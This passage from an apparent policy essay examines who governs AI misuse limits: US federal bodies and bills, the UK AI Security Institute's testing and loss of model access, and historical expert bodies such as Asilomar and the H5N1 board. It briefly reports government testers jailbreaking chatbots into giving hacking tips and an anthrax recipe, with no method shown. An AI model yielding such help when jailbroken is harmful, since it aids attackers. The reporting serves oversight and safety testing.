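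The Court left open an exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A body that only tests models and reports on them might qualify, although courts could disagree. If it does, Congress could protect its testers from dismissal, but would have to give any power to block a model to officials outside that body. This separation may not lose much, because protected testers could publish what they found, and voters could see what officials who answer to the president decided to do about it.

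### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump gave a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, the job of coordinating federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Ferguson's role shows how far the FTC has moved from its original design, in which Congress set the commission apart from the president.

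The members have considerable powers in their own jobs, but the Force has few known powers as a group. El Cronista notes that Trump's announcement did not specify any authority. The announcement also did not give the Force a role in enforcing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge that executives of six AI companies had signed in September. Clayton, a former head of the SEC, has said the group will look at existing law and at what Congress could do. He gave the example of finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry.

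*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted a charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting. They agreed to commission the president's science advisers to write a report on risks, covering subjects including biosecurity and dual-use applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

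This could improve measurement, but it would not determine what any developer should refuse. If dozens of users found the same way to make a model explain how to grow a pathogen, officials would hear about it and could warn other developers.

The Force's leaders have also warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. On 3 December they and other officials met the companies that had signed the accord. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board would aim to meet by that same January date to review compliance. The controls in the statement are mainly about models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways,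 and less about what users may ask.

Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked in the AP report what role government testing would play if companies also hire their own evaluators. The AP notes that companies can limit these evaluators' access and stop using them. A government tester should be harder to dismiss, but the center also depends on developers' cooperation because its agreements are voluntary.

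The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as its contact with the Force. It can help prosecute someone who uses a model to attack a hospital, but the model's developer still decides whether the model will assist with the attack. The task force will also write guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures. Developers might follow that guidance to avoid legal trouble, which would give prosecutors some indirect influence over safeguards.

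### Whether releases need informal approval

Companies may already need the administration's permission in practice to release advanced AI models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a Senate bill that would require approval before each such release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach", but they make this remark in passing and give no example.

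The formal record suggests otherwise. The June order denies any licensing power, the accord is voluntary, and the Force has announced no rule about releases. The best evidence for informal approval is that the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, also in June, until Lutnick was satisfied. Rivals that saw this have good reason to consult officials before their next release, whether or not any rule requires it. But one case does not show that every company now waits for approval.

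If companies do wait, the government has real power over releases with very little democratic control. A licensing law would specify what a developer had to prove, and a court could check whether officials had applied it correctly. Anthropic could challenge its exclusion from military contracts because the government had made formal decisions under particular statutes, but a company that delays a model after a phone call has no such decision to take to court. Officials could use the same call to protect people from a dangerous model or to win a concession for a favoured company, and the public would not find out what they had asked for.

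### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace these arrangements with a regulator with a statutory mandate. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create such a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would test the models and how far the government's power would extend.

| Bill | Standards and testing | Power over releases | Status in early December 2026 |
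|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations check developers, with no binding federal safety standards | The government could block dangerous models | In the House since July; its Democratic sponsor has revised it without her original Republican partner |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations check developers | Advanced models would need approval before release | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
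| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models against government standards | The commerce secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four other sponsors from both parties, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the original bill required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan's new version would expand safety incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Since the new version has no binding safety standards, developers would probably still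 set their own limits on help with virology, unless a model seemed dangerous enough for the government to block it.

The MONITOR Act would give officials more influence over misuse limits. They could refuse to approve a model until its developer tightened its limit on virology questions, or perhaps loosened a limit that was delaying vaccine research. Either way, officials would be deciding how much risk the public should accept, unless Congress had already done so.

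The SAFE AI Act would change the center the most. The draft, which still calls the center CAISI, would let it require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. It would also make developers liable when their models harm other people through unintended actions. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

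The center would need many more staff to use these powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, argues that a requirement to pass tests before release binds companies only to the extent that the center can test them. It also says that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. A center with $10 million a year and an acting director would struggle to test every major release.

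A statutory regulator would probably be easier to challenge than the present center. Under general US law, agencies usually have to publish proposed rules, consider public comments and defend the final rules in court. A virologist could then object to a draft limit and show how it would delay her work. Stricter state rules would also stay in force, because none of the three bills overrides them. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the rules for frontier developers.

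Tam notes that none of the federal proposals had become law by the end of November. Bills that do not pass before the present Congress ends in early January will lapse. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them, based on Lau and colleagues' count of 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

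### Tucker's conditions

Tucker's seven conditions apply to agencies insulated from politics, and the center is not insulated. While it published its reports, it came fairly close to his alternative, in which experts advise and politicians decide. White House officials may now hear its advice sooner than before, but members of Congress have had to ask why the reports stopped, and voters cannot see the results.

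His conditions also show what the center would need if Congress gave it more power. The center fails the first condition because legislators have not specified its goal. It avoids big choices about values only because it makes no binding decisions. The NSA's director comes closer to such a choice when deciding which hacking abilities make a model "covered", although the immediate consequence is only an invitation to share the model with the government.

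The center is one of the few organizations outside the AI companies that can test unreleased models without their safeguards. But Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. An evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Outside experts might notice such gaps if the center published its methods.

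Congress has some oversight because it can call in the acting director and change the budget. But an informal reporting line makes it hard to tell who gave which instruction. Public esteem, another of his conditions, is also low when directors leave within months and nobody outside the government can read their work.

*Slaughter* makes it especially hard for a regulator to offer the commitment Tucker wants, because a president can now dismiss officials who keep to a settled policy. Congress could provide some of that commitment by setting the acceptable level of risk in a statute. A president could then replace the regulator but could not change the standard without Congress. The SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would leave such standards to officials, and the FRONTIER Act would have no binding standards.

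## The record of the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has much the same legal standing as the US center. Ministers created it, no statute defines its purpose, and it cannot tell a company what its models must refuse. But it has far more money, it has kept publishing findings, and the ministers responsible for it sit in Parliament, where other members can question them.

### A body that ministers made

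Sunak announced the institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The idea grew out of a Downing Street meeting earlier that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the New York Times profile carried by The Indian Express. The leaders of three companies the institute tests therefore had some part in its creation. Experts on regulatory capture worry about companies influencing an agency's agenda in this way, although here it led to more scrutiny of the companies.

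The AI Security Institute has described itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By autumn 2026, the Cabinet Office was speaking on its behalf. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, then held posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, showed how easily a minister can change the institute when he announced at a security conference in Munich in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others in his department. He had also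 "instructed" it to test models wherever they came from, and had set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

This brought the institute's work closer to misuse limits, and many people would probably approve of the new priorities. But MPs did not vote on them, and a later minister could also drop biological weapons from the list without a vote.

Voters have indirect authority over the institute through a short chain. They elect MPs, the government needs their support to stay in office, and a minister in that government directs the institute. Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed. Select committees, made up of MPs who scrutinize departments, can call ministers to give evidence, and the Commons votes on departments' spending. AI companies have no comparable obligations to British voters.

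MPs have learned less than these arrangements suggest. In January 2026 a member asked whether the institute had received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied in a written answer that the government gave no "running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities.

The Commons Business and Trade Committee had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. The transcript in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records that it questioned Narayan in person on 8 July. It asked that month to meet the institute as well. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter of 7 September, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute then offered fell in a parliamentary recess.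 A minister can answer for the institute's policy, but MPs need to question the testers themselves to learn how confident they are in a result.

People affected by the institute's work have no dedicated way to challenge it. Suppose its testers find that a model gives too much help with altered viruses, the developer tightens its filters, and the model then refuses a virologist's legitimate request. She may never learn that the institute was involved. She can complain to the developer or write to her MP, but a court would probably find little to review, because the institute made no decision about her.

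### Testing a line that the developer draws

The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express. In one case its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. They gave the results to the company, as they usually do, and the company decided what to change.

Such a test measures how well a limit holds, but it is much less useful for deciding where the limit should be, especially for dual-use questions like the virologist's.

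The institute can help a developer decide where to set the limit by estimating how much an answer would help an attacker. In his letter, Kyle says the institute's scientists work with the defence ministry's laboratory to assess the dual-use scientific abilities of advanced models. A developer would struggle to match that knowledge of weapons. But the institute's researchers also lack some of the developer's knowledge, because they do not receive information about how companies train their leading models.

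The institute concluded in its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of research, that AI safeguards seemed to be improving (Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). This fits the view that the institute's testing helps, but it does not show how much, since developers were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons.

The institute's assessment of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 shows what a public tester can add. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the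 institute found a significant improvement over earlier models but could not say with certainty whether Mythos could successfully attack well-defended systems.

Without the institute, people outside Anthropic's partners would have had to rely mainly on the company's own claims. Anthropic benefited from a reputation for building a very powerful model and handling it carefully. The institute had no model to sell, and its doubt about well-defended systems was useful to a bank or hospital deciding how worried to be. A company can hire outside reviewers to do similar work, but it chooses and can replace them.

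Publication therefore contributes to accountability but is only part of it. Accountability also requires the power to demand an explanation and to act if it is poor. A voter who read the findings on Mythos could not make Anthropic justify its choice of partners, and neither could the institute. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks.

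The institute also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. When the New York Times described testers obtaining an anthrax recipe from a chatbot, the newspaper agreed for safety reasons not to name the system, so readers did not know which developer to press to do better. The institute could reduce this problem by naming developers once they had fixed a fault, or by giving the names to a parliamentary committee in private. No law requires it to do either, or to publish anything.

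### The loss of access in autumn 2026

Ministers had treated early access to American models as a national strength. One told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was among a handful of organisations given the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before release. In August, Narayan called the arrangement "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

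On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British testers. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this had not happened before with an Anthropic model and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Byrne that month about the omission. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as crediting the institute's "trusted relationships" for the range of models it could test.

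Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* relays a senior US official's explanation that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

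It is less certain that the request is why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1. Mint says only that Anthropic "appears to have followed" it, and the company may have had its own reasons for starting with American organisations. The official's account of the policy is also hard to reconcile with the institute's early test of Astra, unless American testers had finished with that model first.

On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all of them. The White House had reversed its position after he lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that when journalists asked about access, he said a country relying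 on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was.

Narayan had authority from British voters to tell the testers what to examine, but neither he nor the testers could obtain a model that its American developer withheld. If the reports are right, officials in Washington, whom British voters cannot remove, had a large say in when the testers could see one. The institute remained a public body with a responsible minister throughout, but for several weeks that minister could not ensure that it could do its main job.

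One answer is that governments often rely on allies, for intelligence for instance, without losing their democratic standing. Voters elect ministers partly to bargain with other countries. If lobbying restored the access, an elected politician got the public something that a private reviewer would have found much harder to get.

That answer is more convincing when voters can judge the bargain. They learned of the White House's request from unnamed sources, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to more than the one Anthropic model. If Britain offered anything in return for the reversal, such as softer criticism of American policy, voters would need to know that too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, had warned in June of a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access away from open politics.

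A British law could strengthen the institute's position by making early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the American government made a conflicting request, the developer would have to weigh losing the British market against displeasing that government. This might well work for a chatbot with millions of British users, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers.

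### Control of the technology and control by the people

In his speech on 12 October, Narayan said that much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy and security comes from abroad, and that this was "also a question of democratic power". He argued that if the British state cannot control that technology, neither can the people it represents. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* quotes the passage alongside a reply from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society.

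Polo objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government would consider stronger protections, explore changes to a cybersecurity bill and look at the reporting of near misses. She said even the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as the operators of essential services, and not on AI companies.

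Narayan's speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), contains a reply of sorts. He recalled that Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories during the Industrial Revolution, but that they achieved little until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan took this as evidence that a country needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws, and he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

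The history fits his plans rather badly. Before 1833, Britain had factory laws but lacked the means to enforce them, whereas now it has more than a hundred technical experts but no law specifying what developers' models must refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute had reached much the same conclusion in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarizes its report, which praised the AI Security Institute's technical capacity but called for a regulator able to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm.

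Polo's objection is therefore the stronger one on misuse limits. Narayan set control as the standard, but his plans let the companies choose the limits. His argument also has a gap that new powers alone would not fill. A state needs control over AI before its people can have any through it, but the people also need control over the state. If ministers could secretly order a developer to change its virology limit, Britain would have more power over the company, but its voters might have no more than before.

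### What the money buys

Comparisons with the US center often mismatch time periods, setting the UK institute's total of £360 million beside the center's $10 million for one year. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, in *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, puts the institute's yearly budget at about £66 million. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, that is about $88 million, or nearly nine times the center's allocation. The £66 million figure comes from one outlet, but it roughly agrees with the AP's estimate that the center's budget is an eighth of the institute's.

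On 24 October, ahead of the budget, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government also promised £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The laboratory will not set misuse limits, but if it spots outbreaks sooner, a successful attack would do less damage, and a looser limit on virology questions would be easier to defend.

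The institute needs money largely because it competes with AI developers for staff. Employees below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions to work there. Good pay gives testers less reason to please a developer they might later work for, though developers still pay far more.

Some of the institute's leaders have had close ties to the industry. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah raised a more troubling case at another public body, ARIA, which invests public money in research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on at ARIA. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked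 Narayan what safeguards existed. The case shows how few people have the relevant experience, though it does not show that Anthropic influenced the institute.

More money does not solve the problem of access. Business Standard calls the institute the world's best-funded government AI body of its kind, but it still had to wait for access to the models.

### Bills and committee reports

The government once planned to give the institute a firmer legal basis. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that a bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have made it somewhat more independent of ministers. In a written answer in March 2025, the government still described legislation on the most powerful systems as its ambition.

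In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, did not commit to doing so and answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Baroness Lloyd took the same position for the government in the Lords in October, in an answer also titled *AI Security Institute* (2025).

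Regulating AI at the point of use works for a hospital that uses AI to read scans, because the hospital already has a regulator. It works poorly against misuse, because nobody regulates an anonymous person who asks a chatbot about a pathogen. The most practical place to stop a dangerous answer is in the model or the filters around it.

Pressure for AI legislation grew in 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one peer said AI principles should be written into law and called public engagement crucial (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

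The same month, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI that would ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the authorities (Mondaq, 2026). Private members' bills seldom pass without government support. Even if it passed, this one would not affect most misuse limits, since a chatbot can give useful advice on growing a virus without being able to overpower a government.

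Members of the Lords proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres as a last resort. The government rejected the amendments. The Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from misusing systems elsewhere. The second point also somewhat weakens the case for a purely British limit on virology questions. It is a reason to seek international agreement as well as a domestic rule, but it does not justify letting each company set its own limit.

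The most detailed proposal came in November from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarizes its report. Developers had told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed they applied different safety thresholds and judged their own compliance. The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no defined thresholds for acceptable risk, no power to compel access to models, and inadequate routes to redress.

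The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept, and the institute to supply the technical evidence. A separate statutory regulator would enforce the requirements, with power to delay or forbid a release and to suspend a service. The committee also says that companies, citizens and MPs should be able to find out who sets the requirements, what evidence supports them and how to challenge them.

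The plan separates measuring risk from deciding how much risk to accept. Keeping enforcement out of the institute might also help its testers, because developers may be more open with people who cannot punish them. But the regulator would still need the testers' findings, so developers would probably become more guarded, which makes a legal right of access more important.

By early December the government had apparently not introduced a bill on frontier AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of select committee chairs that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plans for a cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement on four guardrails. One guardrail would let independent experts check how developers manage risk, and another includes keeping AI away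 from bad actors. He asked companies to be transparent and work with the institute.

Burnham also had the institute publish a letter it had sent him the day before. In it, the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Experts had advised an elected leader, the public could read the advice, and MPs could question him about it the same day. The warning was about losing control of AI, not about what models should refuse, but the institute could advise on a virology limit in the same way.

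### Tucker's conditions

The institute is not insulated from politics, so Tucker's seven conditions fit it only loosely. It is closer to his alternative, in which experts advise and politicians decide. The published letter to Burnham is a good example. On misuse limits, however, the institute usually advises a developer, which then decides.

Tucker's first condition requires legislators to specify an agency's goal, and they have not done so for the institute. Kyle named the harms that matter in his letter but did not say how much useful research Britain should give up to prevent them. Tucker would forbid the institute to make that choice of values, and it avoids doing so only because companies make the choice instead. The institute also cannot help politicians commit to a settled policy while a minister can rewrite its remit in a letter.

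The institute's tools work when developers cooperate. Byrne's struggle to arrange a meeting suggests that Parliament's oversight of it is weaker than it looks. Outside experts can check the findings the institute publishes but not those it keeps private. It does best on public esteem. Security specialists cite its work, and prime ministers have been proud of it. But much of that reputation depends on getting access to models before almost anyone else, which American companies and officials can deny.

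The regulator the Commons committee wants would have a clearer mandate and could enforce its rules. But the committee would let ministers set the acceptable level of risk, and they could change it without a vote, under the same pressures that make Tucker doubt politicians' commitments. Parliament could prevent this by writing the level into the statute or requiring both Houses to approve any level ministers propose.

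## Comparisons with expert bodies in other fields

The Commons committee's plan, in which experts supply the evidence and elected politicians decide how much risk to accept, resembles the way Britain decided on a contested fertility treatment in 2015. American scientists had already tried two other arrangements. In the 1970s, biologists wrote the first safety rules for their own experiments. In 2011 and 2012, a board of experts advised the US government on whether journals should publish dangerous research, but had no power to decide.

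### Asilomar and the federal rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut could spread disease. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how, in July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major public funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines.

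Berg then chose about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, to meet at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and work out how the research could resume. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. On the last morning, the participants debated a statement that the organizers had spent the night writing. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement, which let most work resume with safeguards but held back some experiments. The NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time that week and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH released fuller guidelines in June 1976.

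Neither voters nor Congress had asked the scientists at Asilomar to decide anything. Their rules gained public authority only when the NIH adopted them, and then only over laboratories that took federal money. During the meeting, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter, signed by several biologists, arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technique alone and calling for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

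Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that more moderate scientists also wanted public discussion but thought scientists should take the lead in proposing policy. They believed they had the expertise to tell whether the risks of a line of research outweighed its benefits. Dahl would object that weighing risks against benefits is not a scientific skill.

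The scientists also had gaps in their technical knowledge. When a British specialist in bacterial epidemics challenged one working group, its members sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. Self-interest played a part too. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists about lawsuits and outside regulators, and Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show the world that they could finish the job themselves.

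Still, they stopped potentially valuable work before anyone forced them to, and their rules lasted for several years. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported an overflow crowd at the NIH's open meeting in December 1977 on whether to relax its guidelines. The NIH did not substantially loosen the Asilomar rules until the end of 1978, after scientists concluded that the usual laboratory bacteria were unlikely to become dangerous. Parts of the original agreement were still in the federal guidelines in 1990. Fredrickson directed the NIH for part of this period, so he is not neutral, but his account includes much that reflects badly on the Asilomar meeting.

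### The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard and MIT wanted to do recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, whose residents had played no part in making the federal rules for such research. After two public hearings in the summer of 1976, the elected city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also voted to create a review board, and none of its nine members were doing scientific research.

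The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976) how he had chosen the board's members. He rejected a panel of scientists because they disagreed about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find any who had not already taken a position. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Instead he appointed residents from different walks of life, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. The city's health commissioner chaired the board, which could hire scientific consultants, ask the universities for reports and laboratory plans, and take questions from residents.

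In December 1976 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with further restrictions. The council made the recommendations law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) differed from the federal rules in several ways:

- It applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it.
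- It banned the most hazardous experiments, which the federal guidelines allowed in the most secure laboratories.
- It required safety committees at the universities to include technicians and at least one outsider approved by a city health board.
- It added precautions for permitted work. Laboratories had to train all their staff, test organisms for resistance to antibiotics, try to detect whether any had escaped into workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
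- It created a city committee to review research proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

The board therefore accepted most of the experts' technical work but changed who had to follow the rules, who checked compliance and how much risk the city would take. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard professors who disagreed about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them. This is evidence that ordinary people can handle such questions, although it is only one case, and few cities have so many scientists available to explain them.

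The arrangement has long outlasted the controversy. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) still required all such work to follow the federal guidelines and local health rules. Procedures published by the Cambridge Biosafety Committee (2009) required anyone who wanted to use recombinant DNA in the city to get a permit first.

### Advice on two bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu is closer to AI misuse, because it concerned information that could help both researchers and attackers. In October 2011 two research groups submitted papers on laboratory-altered forms of the virus to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, recommended that the papers leave out key details. The board feared that someone could use the data to create and release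 a highly dangerous virus (CIDRAP, *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*), and that there could be an accident if more laboratories took up the work (Butler and Ledford, 2012, *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*).

About three months later, the board reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board met on 29 and 30 March to examine revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Yoshihiro Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Ron Fouchier's after further review and revision.

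The board considered new and clarified information in the papers, the views of more influenza experts, unpublished data on the disease and "relevant security information", according to a statement by NIH director Francis Collins reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the government had adopted a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The policy came out the day before the board announced its change of mind, though the timing alone does not show that it influenced anyone's vote.

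A board should change its advice when it gets better evidence, but outsiders could not judge whether the new evidence justified this change because they could not see all of it. The 12–6 split is also hard to interpret, since the members may have disagreed about the facts or, as the argument from inductive risk would suggest, about how much risk was acceptable. If they disagreed about acceptable risk, their expertise gave the majority no special claim to prevail.

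The board only advised Collins and the US health secretary, who answered to an elected president. The secretary agreed with its recommendations on 20 April, according to NSABB's *DUR-Related USG Activities and Materials*. *Nature*'s editor had already said that the journal intended to publish as soon as possible, subject to any outstanding legal or regulatory issues. The chain of authority was therefore short but visible. Experts advised, an official publicly accepted their advice, and a private journal published the research. One weakness was that the NIH had paid for the research and its director was among those advised, so the government was partly judging its own case.

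The US center and the UK institute give much of their advice to developers privately. They could copy the biosecurity board by publishing their recommendations, any dissenting votes and the name of the official who accepted or rejected each recommendation, without publishing the dangerous details.

### Parliament votes on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria produce the energy that cells need. Faults in them can pass from mother to child and cause severe, sometimes fatal, disease. By 2010, researchers in Newcastle had developed techniques that would replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's healthy ones, so that she could have a healthy child who was genetically hers. British law prohibited the treatment, but Parliament had amended it in 2008 to let ministers propose regulations allowing such treatment.

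The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, gathered much of the evidence. It convened a panel of experts who had no direct or commercial interest in the outcome, and the panel reported on safety in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time, it found no sign that the techniques were unsafe but recommended further experiments.

Two cabinet ministers also asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue* (2015). The exercise combined events open to anyone with discussions among people chosen by stratified random sampling, which Participedia lists among the exercise's methods. This sampling draws at random from different groups so that participants roughly reflect the population.

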